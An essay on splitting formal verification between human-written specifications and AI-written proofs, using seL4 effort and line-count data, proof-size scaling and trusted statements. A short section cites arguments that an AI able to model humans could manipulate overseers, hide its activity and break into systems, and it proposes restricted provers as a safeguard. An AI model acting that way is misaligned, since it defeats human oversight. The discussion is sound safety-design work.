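# Human-written specifications and machine-written proofs: effort ratios and the limits of the division

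## The proposed division of labour and its five premises

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that software does what its makers intend. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the software must or must not do, and someone then constructs a proof that the code meets it. For decades the same few specialists did both jobs, and the proofs took so much labour that most software projects never considered them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

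AI has changed the second job, writing the proofs. In the personal account *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who had largely moved from verification to software testing, describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. The obvious proposal is that people write the specifications and machines write the proofs. A stricter form adds that the proving machine should have no knowledge of people. People would put whatever matters about users and attackers into the specification, and the AI would work only on the mathematics.

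### Specification, proof, checker and refinement

Take a function that receives two whole numbers, x and y, and returns the larger one, m. A course handout, the University of Scranton's *Two Examples of Deriving Selection Commands*, gives the exact definition:

(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y

That line is a specification, and it leaves open how a program finds m. One possible program is "if x ≥ y, return x; otherwise return y". We can prove that it meets the specification by considering two cases. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, so m = x and the first condition holds. The second holds because m and x are equal, and the third, m ≥ y, holds by the assumption that x ≥ y. If x < y, the program returns y, and the same steps work with x and y exchanged. These are the only cases, so the program is right for every pair of numbers. Testing could not establish this in practice, since two 32-bit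 numbers can form about 18 billion billion pairs.

A proof checker is a small program, inside a tool such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Suppose a program should return the larger of x and y but always returns x. A proof that it is correct would have to derive x ≥ y even when x < y. No rule of logic allows that, so the checker would reject the proof, whoever wrote it. De Moura, the designer of Lean, writes in the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the part that needs trust is a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely.

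The case for AI provers rests on the difference between finding a proof, which can take years, and checking it, which is mechanical. Donaldson describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". The model's mistakes waste time and computing power, but a working checker will not accept a false proof. The British funding agency ARIA likewise writes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

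Verifiers describe a large system at several levels of detail and connect the levels by refinement, a proof that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. In a slightly changed version of the example, the function reports which number is larger, "first" or "second". The abstract description allows either answer when the numbers are equal. The program tests whether x ≥ y, so it always answers "first" on a tie. This is one of the two answers the description allows, so the program refines the description.

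A programmer might now go a level lower and replace the comparison with a subtraction, computing x − y and answering "second" if the result is negative. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but if x is 2 billion and y is −2 billion, the difference is 4 billion, which does not fit in a signed 32-bit number. On a machine that wraps such results round, the stored value is negative and the function wrongly answers "second". Nobody can complete the refinement proof for this version, because it fails at the step where the overflow happens.

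Operating systems keep running and have no single answer to compare, so their refinement proofs compare states and steps instead. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used a relation R that pairs states s of the detailed system with states σ of the abstract one. They showed that whenever R pairs s with σ and the detailed system can move from s to s′, the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. The abstract system could therefore have done whatever the detailed one does. Refinements also chain, so if the code refines a middle description that refines the abstract one, the code refines the abstract one too.

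seL4 itself is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. In 2009 a team in Sydney reported a machine-checked proof that its C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, on the assumption that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct. Its scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows the levels at work. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready, or none. The level below fixes a priority order and adds queues to search, and the C code implements the queues.

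### Why leave minds out

A model of minds is a representation, inside an AI system, of what people or other agents believe, want or will do. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (February 2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without modelling humans. They worry partly about manipulation, because a system that can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will miss can much more easily break into secure systems, hide its activity and steer its overseers. They also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programming slip reversed the sign of an AI's objective, they would rather the objective concerned puzzle solving than anything close to human preferences, because the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people want. They expect a system without human models to be easier to audit independently, and they raise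 the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They don't present these arguments as decisive, and they list several reasons why human models may be hard to avoid.

The restricted prover applies Kumar and Garrabrant's idea to verification. It is an AI system that finds proofs and has been built or trained not to contain models of minds. It takes in a formal statement, some code and a library of proved results, and returns either a proof or the point at which it got stuck. Kumar and Garrabrant name theorem proving as a complex task that people can specify without reference to humans. They also ask how anyone would turn a solution to such a task into a better future, and secure software is at least a partial answer.

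The nearest earlier proposal is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes as a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internals to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger considered this narrowness a drawback because, for example, such a system could not help to align other AI systems with people, since its safety depends on not reasoning about people at all. A restricted prover is narrower still, and its output goes to a proof checker, whereas a STEM AI might produce a design for a drug or a machine that someone would have to judge. Research on giving up breadth for safety continues, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to a large toolkit for limiting the autonomy, generality or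 intelligence of systems in safety-critical roles.

### The five premises

Security seems an awkward place to try this division of labour, because attackers make plans and the prover has no notion of a plan. Explaining how such a prover could show that a system withstands a planned attack requires five premises.

1. Specifications are a small part of the work. seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months (one person-month is the work of one person for a month), against eleven person-years for the proof specific to that kernel. If other projects look similar, people can keep the specification for themselves and still hand over most of the labour. Kleppmann leans on the same contrast, calling a specification "vastly easier and quicker" to write than a proof by hand.

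2. Everything the project must know about attackers can be put into statements that people write. The usual device is to replace the attacker with the words "for all". The proof about the larger of two numbers covers every x and y, including a pair that somebody picked in the hope of breaking the program, and no step in it depends on who picked them or why. Klein and colleagues treated programs running on seL4 in this way. Their model lets a user program change anything within its reach, arbitrarily, so the theorem covers all users, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". ARIA makes the general case: for attacks that consist only of sending data to running code, the attack surface is bounded and, in principle, people can describe all of it. The agency sets aside social engineering, misconfiguration, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels (leaks through such things as power use).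 A specification is adversary-aware if it states what must hold whatever an attacker does, and also what the attacker can do and observe.

3. Proving can be done without a model of minds. Once people have fixed the statement, whether a given series of steps proves it is a question of logic. The premise claims more than that. It holds that the search for those steps also needs no knowledge of people, only skill in choosing lemmas, splitting cases and finding invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state the system can reach.

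4. The specification can be settled by people, with little coming back from the prover. When a proof fails, the prover may have been too weak, the code may be wrong, or the specification may be wrong. Take the faulty subtraction again. The function's owners could repair the code, or they could declare that it need only handle small numbers, and the choice depends on what they want the function for. De Moura treats discoveries of this kind as a normal part of proving: the AI either constructs a proof or finds that the specification needs revision. The premise is that such questions are few, and plain enough for a restricted prover to report them in formal terms. Long negotiations over what the owners really meant would call for a prover that understands the owners.

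5. People can tell whether a specification says what they mean. A proof checker is no help with this. Suppose the person specifying the larger of two numbers forgets the first condition and asks only for m ≥ x and m ≥ y. A program that adds the two numbers, ignoring any minus signs, satisfies both conditions. It has a perfectly valid proof, and given 3 and 5 it returns 8. Klein and colleagues grant the point for seL4, whose proof does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour a user expects. The argument relies on somebody reading the specification and noticing the missing line.

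Not everyone who favours the division of labour needs all five premises. Kleppmann wants cheaper verified software and would accept proofs from any AI, including one that knows a great deal about people, because the checker rejects bad proofs whatever their source. For his purpose, it matters little whether written statements can capture everything about attackers in advance, or whether a mindless system could do the proving. Those two premises become essential when the prover has to be restricted. The other three, which concern the effort of writing specifications, what the prover sends back, and whether people can read what they are approving, matter in either case.

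### A strong and a weak version

Supporters of the division also differ over how much people must write. In the strong version, people write every trusted statement, meaning the specification and the unproved assumptions about hardware, users and attackers. In the weak version, an AI drafts these statements and people only approve them.

De Moura mostly describes the strong version of the division, in which future engineers spend more time writing specifications and models and less time on code. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, comes close to this in practice with a case study of a service that transfers money between bank accounts. A person writes the specification in ordinary language with some light mathematics. A language model reviews it for ambiguity, drafts proofs about it and generates the program. Farchi's proofs cover only the specification, so the step from specification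 to code relies on the AI without a refinement proof.

The weak version already has working examples. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist spent five weeks directing a small group of AI agents in building a stack from application code down to a processor design. The person asks for something in English, and the agents return an implementation, a specification, a proof connecting the two, a set of tests, and a "certificate" that restates the specification in simpler vocabulary. The checker confirms that the specification implies the certificate, so the certificate may be weaker than what the agents proved but never stronger. Hickey said what was wanted and read the statements that had been proved, but read none of the proofs. In the project behind *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a human likewise set the intent and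 reviewed the specifications, while AI agents wrote all the theories, proofs and code.

Some practices divide the work less strictly. De Moura suggests that a person and an AI write a slow but obviously correct program together and use it as the specification. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two are equivalent.

The choice between the strong and weak versions matters a good deal for the restricted prover. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted vague tasks turned into precise ones "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans", and they found it hard to see how anyone could automate that step without modelling humans. The strong version meets their condition because people do the translating. In the weak version, an AI that turns "give me the bigger number" into three formal conditions has to work out what the speaker wants. A project that combines the weak version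 with a restricted prover probably needs a second AI that does model people, and a human to approve what passes from one AI to the other.

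## How large a specification is next to its proof

The first premise is that specifications are a small part of the work. Most of the detailed evidence comes from seL4, whose team recorded what each stage of the project produced and, more roughly, how long it took.

### seL4 in lines and in months

Klein and colleagues wrote the abstract specification in 4,900 lines of Isabelle. They also produced a lower-level executable specification, a detailed design that defines every data structure the C code would need. They first wrote this design as a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a translator turned its 5,700 lines into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. The C code has 8,700 lines.

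Two refinement proofs connect the three levels. The upper proof, between the abstract and executable specifications, has 110,000 lines, and the lower proof, between the executable specification and the C code, has 55,000. Together they total 165,000 lines, about 34 for each line of abstract specification.

| Part of the project | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, with its design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
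| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Upper refinement proof | 8 person-years |
| Lower refinement proof | just under 3 person-years |
| Proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 person-years |

The two refinement proofs account for the eleven person-years of proof specific to the kernel, and more than half of that time went into invariants. The team proved over 150 of them, which took 80% of the effort on the upper proof, or about 6.4 person-years. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something. One invariant is that if a reply capability for a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. This takes one sentence to state, but the team had to show that no kernel operation can make it false.

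The seL4 team added reply capabilities to the kernel's design after finishing the first version of the upper proof. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. A new system call that only ran several existing ones in a row needed less than a week of proof work. A team at UCLA had the same difficulty in the late 1970s, when it tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs, and it too concluded that invariants took most of the effort.

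Many people quote looser figures for seL4: 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The 20 person-years include nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The 200,000 lines include libraries and proofs that software generated automatically. Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the original seL4 paper, objects to the looser figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog, microkerneldude.

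The seL4 team is partly responsible for the confusion. Its own web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the loose pair of figures without the breakdown. The error matters for the first premise because dividing by 20 years instead of 11 makes the specification seem about half as large a part of the work as it was.

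### What to count as the human share

If people spend h person-months on the specification and the proof takes p person-months, the human share of the work is h/(h + p). seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months and its kernel-specific proof took 11 person-years, or 132 person-months, so the human share is 4/(4 + 132), or about 3%. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. If the specification still took 4 person-months, the share would be about 5%.

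These figures are too low if people also do the design. Before the abstract specification was written, the kernel's designers had built a first, limited version in Haskell, and so had already made many of the decisions that the specification records. Adding two person-years for this prototype and three person-months for the executable specification brings the human share to 31 of 163 person-months, or 19%.

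There are reasonable arguments for and against adding them. An AI could write the executable specification, because the two proofs check it against the levels above and below, so nobody has to trust it. The prototype is harder to hand over. It ran real programs on a hardware simulator, and the designers used it to find out what kind of kernel they wanted, which people would probably want to keep doing themselves. But they would have needed a design even if nobody had verified the kernel. Much of the work on the prototype is an ordinary part of building a kernel, and I don't expect any method of proof to remove it.

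In a later part of the seL4 project, the specification took a much larger share of the effort. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a second model of the kernel, more abstract than the abstract specification and written at the level of capDL, a language for describing which capabilities each part of a system holds. Three main contributors spent 7.2 person-months writing the model, and a team of four or five spent 17.2 person-months proving that the abstract specification refines it. The model took 30% of the combined effort.

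The capDL proof probably took little effort because it connected two abstract descriptions, without any C code, and because the team had already proved the kernel's main invariants. Integrity, the property that nothing changes data without permission, was also proved about the abstract specification, in 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimated that this was an order of magnitude less than a proof about the code itself would have taken. Confidentiality took about five times as long as integrity. Part of the original eleven years' work thus supported later proofs. Once a project has done such work, each further property needs less proof, and the people who state the properties do a larger share of what remains.

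The 3% and the 30% also come from records of different quality. For capDL the team went through every contributor's effort week by week, whereas the figures for the original specification and proof are rough estimates. If the abstract specification took eight months rather than the estimated four, its share would be nearly 6%. Still, the specification, which is the part left to people, is well under half of the work by every count. The size of its share matters mostly for how much there is to gain from automating the proof. If proving took no human labour, total labour would fall about 34-fold at the lowest share and little more than 3-fold at the highest.

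### Six systems and an objection to ratios

For other verified systems, line counts are easier to find than records of effort. Heiser collected line counts for six systems by correcting a table from a research paper that he left unnamed, and he disguised two of the systems. CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications with the software beneath them. In an interactive proof, people write the steps and a tool checks them, while in an automated proof a solver searches for the steps and people supply hints where it gets stuck.

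| System | Kind of proof | Code (thousands of lines) | Specification (thousands) | Proof (thousands) | Proof-to-code ratio | Proof-to-specification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| "XXX" | automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
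| "YYY" | automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

In every row, the proof is several times longer than the specification, as the first premise requires. But the specification's share of their combined lines varies widely, from about 1.5% in CertiKOS to about 17% in YYY.

Heiser published the table to argue that people should stop comparing such ratios. He mainly criticizes the proof-to-code ratio, which doesn't measure how much a team has proved. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function can meet it by ignoring the numbers in its input and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. Requiring every number in the result to come from the input rules this out, but still allows the function to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification is complete only when it also requires each number to occur equally often in both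 lists. The code can stay the same while each added condition makes the proof longer. A low proof-to-code ratio may therefore mean that the team worked efficiently or that it proved very little.

Dividing by the length of the specification partly solves this problem, since a more demanding specification is usually longer. But comparing the ratios makes sense only if proof length grows in proportion to specification length. If it grows faster, a large system will have a high ratio however skilled its provers are. This would affect seL4 most, since its specification is the largest of the six.

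The ratios of the automated systems are low partly because a solver finds many proof steps that never appear in the source files. Ironclad's 33,000 lines are only the part of the proof that people still had to supply. That figure is useful to anyone who wants to verify software with today's solvers, but it is much less informative about how work would divide between people and an AI that supplied that part too.

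The ratio also depends heavily on which statements are counted as specification. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) measured a public library of Isabelle proofs that then held about a million lines. Proofs made up 58% of it, statements of lemmas 19% and definitions 8%, or only about two lines of proof for each line of statement or definition. Most of those lemmas, however, exist only to help prove something else. The proposed division of labour leaves them to the prover, so they should be counted as the machine's work even though they look like specification.

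### The quadratic relation

Heiser expects proof to outgrow specification because of a study of Isabelle proofs by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The lemmas came from six projects: four parts of the seL4 proofs, a formal model of a Java-like language, and a verified SAT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. In each project, the length of a lemma's proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement.

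The result depends on the measure of size, which *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) describes in detail. The size of a statement is the number of different named definitions needed to write it, including those it depends on indirectly through other definitions. For example, a lemma might say that the queue of waiting threads is sorted. If "sorted" depends on 2 other definitions and "queue of waiting threads" on 40, with no overlap, the statement has size 44, counting those two definitions themselves. The size of the proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, plus the lines for every other lemma in the same project that the proof uses, directly or indirectly.

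This count can make a statement look harder than it is. "Every thread is either waiting or not waiting" is true by pure logic, but it mentions threads, whose definition may depend on hundreds of others. The researchers therefore made a second, idealised count, which leaves out every definition that the proof never uses. This improved the fit considerably. On the plain count, the curves accounted for between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof length, depending on the project, and on the idealised count for between 69% and 94%. Nobody can make the idealised count until the proof exists, so it helps to explain a proof's length but cannot predict it.

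For the proof of the abstract specification's invariants, which had the best fit, the curve is

lines of proof ≈ 0.04325s² − 4.4s + 100

where s is the idealised size of the statement. The final theorem of that part has s = 949. The curve gives about 34,900 lines for it, and the actual proof has 32,214.

Matichuk offers a simple reason why proof size would grow with the square of specification size. Showing that each of n properties holds throughout k lines of code takes something like n × k steps. A larger system tends to have both more code and more properties, and doubling both quadruples the work. This fits what happened with seL4's reply capabilities, where a small code change forced the team to revisit invariants across the kernel.

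The curves differ greatly from project to project. The final theorem about integrity in seL4 has an idealised size of 1,083 and took 8,116 lines of new proof. The final theorem for the SAT solver has a size of only 57 and took 21,788 lines. When Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole library, a quadratic curve fitted well for about 50 of its 215 articles, mainly those on software verification. For about half, it fitted poorly or there were too few lemmas to tell. Even among the articles with the best fit, the coefficient of s² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. They concluded that the size of a statement is not enough to estimate the size of its proof.

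More important for the first premise, the study compares lemmas within a project and counts definitions, whereas Heiser's table compares whole systems and counts lines. Klein and colleagues combine the quadratic relation with two other findings from seL4. Effort grows in proportion to lines of proof, and Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* that longer specifications of system calls go with longer code. Together these suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, but Klein and colleagues add that the three studies did not measure quite the same things, and that it still has to be shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the length of a specification.

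Another weakness of the data is that both counts are cumulative, so the counts for a lemma near the end of a project include the lines and definitions of many earlier lemmas. The 15,018 points are therefore far from independent, and a smooth curve through them is weaker evidence than a curve through that many independent points would be. Applying the relation to whole systems is a fairly bold extrapolation.

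### Doubling a system and splitting it up

It is still worth seeing what the extrapolation would imply. Let S be the lines of specification and P the lines of proof, and suppose that

P = aS²

Dividing the size of seL4's proof by the square of its specification's size gives a = 165,000/4,900², or about 0.0069. The same calculation gives 0.0083 for SeKVM and 0.048 for CertiKOS. By this measure, seL4's proof is slightly smaller for its specification than SeKVM's, although its proof-to-specification ratio is more than twice as high. With only six systems, this mainly shows how easily a different measure can reverse a ranking by ratio.

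By this formula, a kernel whose specification was twice as long as seL4's, at 9,800 lines, would need 660,000 lines of proof, four times as many as seL4, for a ratio of 67. If effort keeps pace with lines on both sides, the specification would take eight person-months and the proof 44 person-years, so the human share would fall from 3% to about 1.5%. In general P/S = aS, so the ratio rises in proportion to the size of the system. This is bad for anyone who proves by hand but encouraging for the division of labour, because people's share would shrink as systems became too big to verify in any other way.

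Engineers usually deal with large systems by splitting them into modules. If the specification divides into k equal parts, each has S/k lines and needs a(S/k)² lines of proof, and the total is

k × a(S/k)² = aS²/k = P/k

Four modules of 2,450 lines would need 41,250 lines of proof each, or 165,000 in total, a quarter of the 660,000 for the undivided kernel. In practice the saving would be smaller, because each module needs a statement of what the others may rely on, which makes the total specification longer. If splitting the kernel into k modules multiplies the specification by g, the total proof becomes g²P/k, where P is the size of the undivided proof. Four modules therefore need less proof than the undivided kernel as long as the specification less than doubles, not counting the extra proof that the modules work together as intended.

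Splitting into modules also increases the share that people write. In the example without extra statements, the specification rises from 1.5% of the lines to 5.6%. The statements between modules add work, and if people write them instead of machines, the human share rises further.

Heiser doubts that seL4 itself could be split. In a microkernel, he writes, "almost everything is connected to everything else", because its designers have already moved out whatever could be separated, and much of the effort went into invariants that span the whole kernel. In his experience, verified systems that look similar but simpler have given up some generality or speed. The modular calculation is therefore more promising for software that runs on top of a kernel than for the kernel itself.

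No formula of this kind can hold for every program. Matichuk points out that someone could write a program with Fermat's Last Theorem as a condition to verify, and the theorem is easy to state but took more than 350 years to prove. Conversely, a program might contain 100,000 lines of tangled code but return before running any of them, which would make its proof trivial. Matichuk answers that most software is like neither example, and that verifying it mainly means checking many ordinary properties against a lot of code.

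### One statement, two very different lengths

The formula also leaves out the skill or habits of whoever writes the proof. The Riemann hypothesis shows how much these can matter. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, all have real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The statement takes a few lines in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

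On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Anthropic's AI Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes how they put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and ran several independent proof checkers on the result. These checks did not require anyone to read the 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a similar check by a mathematician at Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

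Five days after the release, lsernau published a proof of about 76,000 lines in *grh-lean*, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. The specification had not changed, so the ratio of proof to specification fell by a factor of more than 220. A formula like P = aS² calibrated on the first proof would have overestimated the length of the second by that factor.

A weaker statement can have a longer proof. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on figures for a Lean library that verifies the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. The library had 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and building it took more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer. This limited result follows at once from the full hypothesis, so proving it now takes little more than the 76,000 lines. The earlier library is so long because of its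 method.

Proofs about software can also shrink, though less dramatically. Matichuk built Eisbach, a language that lets Isabelle users write their own reusable proof procedures, and used it to greatly shorten several existing seL4 proofs without changing the kernel or its specification.

When an AI writes the proof, hours of human work are therefore a better measure than lines of proof of how the work divides. There is little pressure on an AI prover to keep proofs short, and a longer proof makes the specification a smaller fraction of the project without reducing the human work. The AI-written proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, has 1.6 million lines, nearly ten times as many as seL4's, but that number alone is not evidence that the xv6 project left a larger share of the work to machines.

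## Which statements people must write, and where the attacker appears in them

When an AI writes the proofs, the amount of human work left depends on which statements people must get right themselves. A verified system contains thousands of formal statements, and errors in most of them would only waste effort. If the second premise is right, the few that people must get right can contain all the knowledge about attackers that the project needs.

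### Statements that need trust

| Kind of statement | Example from seL4 | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level theorem | The definition of an unauthorised change | The proof may succeed and guarantee something nobody wanted |
| Policy and configuration | Which program may read which memory | The theorem protects the wrong boundaries, or does not apply |
| Environment model | Masked interrupts never arrive | The theorem is true of the model but may fail on the machine |
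| Intermediate specification | The detailed design between the abstract specification and the C code | A refinement proof fails |
| Invariant | A thread is waiting for a reply if a reply capability for it exists | The proof of the invariant fails, or a proof that uses it does |

People have to read and accept the top-level theorem, the policy and the environment model, because no proof checks any of them against something else. Nobody has to trust an intermediate specification, such as seL4's executable specification or the one for its fast path, a hand-tuned version of the code that passes messages between programs. Klein and colleagues wrote a detailed specification of the fast path, proved that the C code implements it, and proved that it refines the existing kernel specification. A mistake in the new specification would have made one of the two proofs fail, so users of the kernel never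 need to read it.

A mistake in the environment model doesn't make the proof fail. seL4's model assumes that an interrupt (a device's signal to the processor) never arrives while the kernel has it masked, or switched off. On one development board, the team often saw spurious interrupts anyway. Under the model, the code that handles them can never run, so a programmer could delete it and the proof would still go through. The team's main defence was to assume little. Where the kernel uses hardware that the model doesn't describe, the specification lets the operation change that hardware's state in any way, so the proof can't rely on the hardware behaving well.

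seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest of the trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the handling of caches, the hardware itself, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The project's history suggests that this is the right place to look for faults. According to the seL4 website, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof finished in 2009. Small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

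A statement leaves the trusted base when someone proves it. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translates C correctly, and a later tool removed that assumption on some processors by checking the compiled program against the C code. Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, still depends on an unproved statement. The proof about its main loop assumes that the kernel's system calls behave as the manual describes, and Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved this from the kernel's abstract specification. The proof is difficult partly because a call that waits for a message returns only after another program has acted, and any number of unrelated system calls may happen in between. People who rely on Microkit have to trust the descriptions until someone finishes these proofs, after which the descriptions will be intermediate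 specifications with a proof on each side.

Whether readers need to trust the abstract specification depends on what they want from the kernel. If they only want it to keep programs apart, a theorem about isolation is enough, and the 4,900 lines describing the kernel's behaviour become a step in its proof. But a kernel that refused every request would also keep programs apart, so anyone who wants the kernel to do something useful still has to know what its system calls do.

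### Why a wrong invariant usually does no harm

No one has to trust the 150 or so invariants of seL4, which matters a lot because they took 80% of the effort on the upper refinement proof. Klein and colleagues sort them into four groups. The first concerns memory, for instance that no two kernel objects overlap. The second concerns types, for instance that a reference to a thread leads to a thread. The third concerns data structures, such as lists that must not loop. The fourth, which took most of the work, concerns the particular ways seL4 operates.

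Many invariants exist to justify shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities and checks only whether the capability for that region has any children. Three invariants make this quick test sufficient:

- If an object holds references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
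- Any capability to an object in the region descends from the region's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second holds a reference that leads back to the first, directly or indirectly.

If the region's capability has no children, then no capability to any object in the region exists, so none of those objects holds a reference. Nothing elsewhere refers to them either, because an object that is referred to must hold a reference leading back. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. A user of seL4 can ignore this reasoning.

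To see why, let I be an invariant. A refinement proof that uses I has to establish three things:

1. I holds in the starting state.
2. If I holds in a state s and the kernel moves from s to s′, then I holds in s′.
3. If I holds in s, every step the kernel can take from s matches a step that the abstract specification allows.

Together these imply that every step of a running kernel matches the abstract specification. The conclusion doesn't contain I, so it doesn't matter who thought of I or why.

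Suppose a prover guesses that every thread in the scheduler's queues is ready to run. This is false in seL4's detailed design, where a queue may contain blocked threads until the scheduler finds and removes them. The prover will get stuck on the second condition, at an operation that blocks a thread without taking it out of its queue. If it guesses something true but useless, such as that the number of queues never changes, it will get stuck on the third. Both guesses waste time, but the prover has not proved anything false.

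The first condition creates one exception. seL4's theorems assume that the invariants hold when the kernel starts running, because the boot code that should establish them is unverified. If two invariants contradict each other, no state can satisfy both. The second and third conditions then hold automatically, since they only concern states where the invariants are true. The checker accepts the proof, but the theorem is vacuous because its assumptions exclude every state the kernel could be in. An AI prover searching for any invariant that works could introduce such a contradiction by accident.

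Verifying the boot code would close this gap, and the seL4 team once verified the design of an earlier version. An easier safeguard is to have the prover produce one example of a state that satisfies every invariant. This rules out contradictions among the invariants, though the real boot code might still leave the machine in some other state.

### Malicious input without an attacker

Functional correctness applies the "for all" device to the whole kernel. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e, the seL4 team proved that

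behaviours(code, s, e) ⊆ behaviours(specification, s, e)

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. The events include system calls with any arguments, interrupts, and whatever programs do between calls. Imagine that an attacker passes the kernel a nonsensical memory address, hoping to crash it. That call belongs to one of the sequences e, and the abstract specification requires an error message in reply, so the code must return that error message too.

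As a result, several familiar kinds of attack no longer work. Klein and colleagues list buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and code injection, in which an attacker gets the kernel to run foreign instructions. No argument passed in a call can crash the kernel or keep it from returning.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code meets its specification, but the specification may itself allow harm. If it included a system call that let any program read all of memory, a correct kernel would have to provide that call. Klein and colleagues write that their proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for all purposes", because security needs a formal definition and depends on the application. The team later supplied such definitions in its theorems about integrity and confidentiality.

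### Who may change what

People specify what integrity requires of a particular system by writing its permissions as a policy, which is a graph. Each node is a label for some programs and their memory, and each arrow gives one label a kind of authority over another. For example, a policy might have two labels, A and B, where B may read A's memory and A may send notifications to B.

For a policy p, the theorem needs two definitions, given here in simplified notation:

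- fits(p, s) means that no program in state s has more authority than p gives it.
- allowed(p, s, s′) means that every difference between s and s′ is a change that p lets the running program make.

Klein and colleagues proved that whenever the kernel moves from s to s′,

fits(p, s) implies allowed(p, s, s′) and fits(p, s′)

This leaves out a few conditions that the correctness proof already supplies. The final part, fits(p, s′), lets the theorem apply again at the next step, and so to a run of any length. In the example, B has no authority to change anything that belongs to A, so A's memory stays the same while B runs, no matter how many system calls B makes or what arguments it passes.

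The theorem excludes policies that would make it useless. The running program must not have complete control over another label, and no label may pass capabilities to another, since authority could then spread beyond what the policy shows. A project can still include a trusted program with wider powers, but must verify separately that the program doesn't misuse them.

So people have to write p and accept the definitions of fits and allowed. This requires knowing how the kernel works. For example, a message can wake a program that was waiting for it, so permission to send a message has to include permission to change the receiver from blocked to running. They also have to make sure the system starts in a state that fits p. seL4 developers can use capDL to describe the configuration they want, and a start-up program, whose design the team verified, then sets it up.

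Nobody describes how B might attack A, which is what the second premise requires. The policy writer has to know that A needs protection from B, but not what B's author is planning.

### Who may learn what

Confidentiality is harder to state because B could read A's memory without changing it. B's memory may change, but that change doesn't show what B has learned. The confidentiality theorem therefore compares two runs of the system that start with different secrets.

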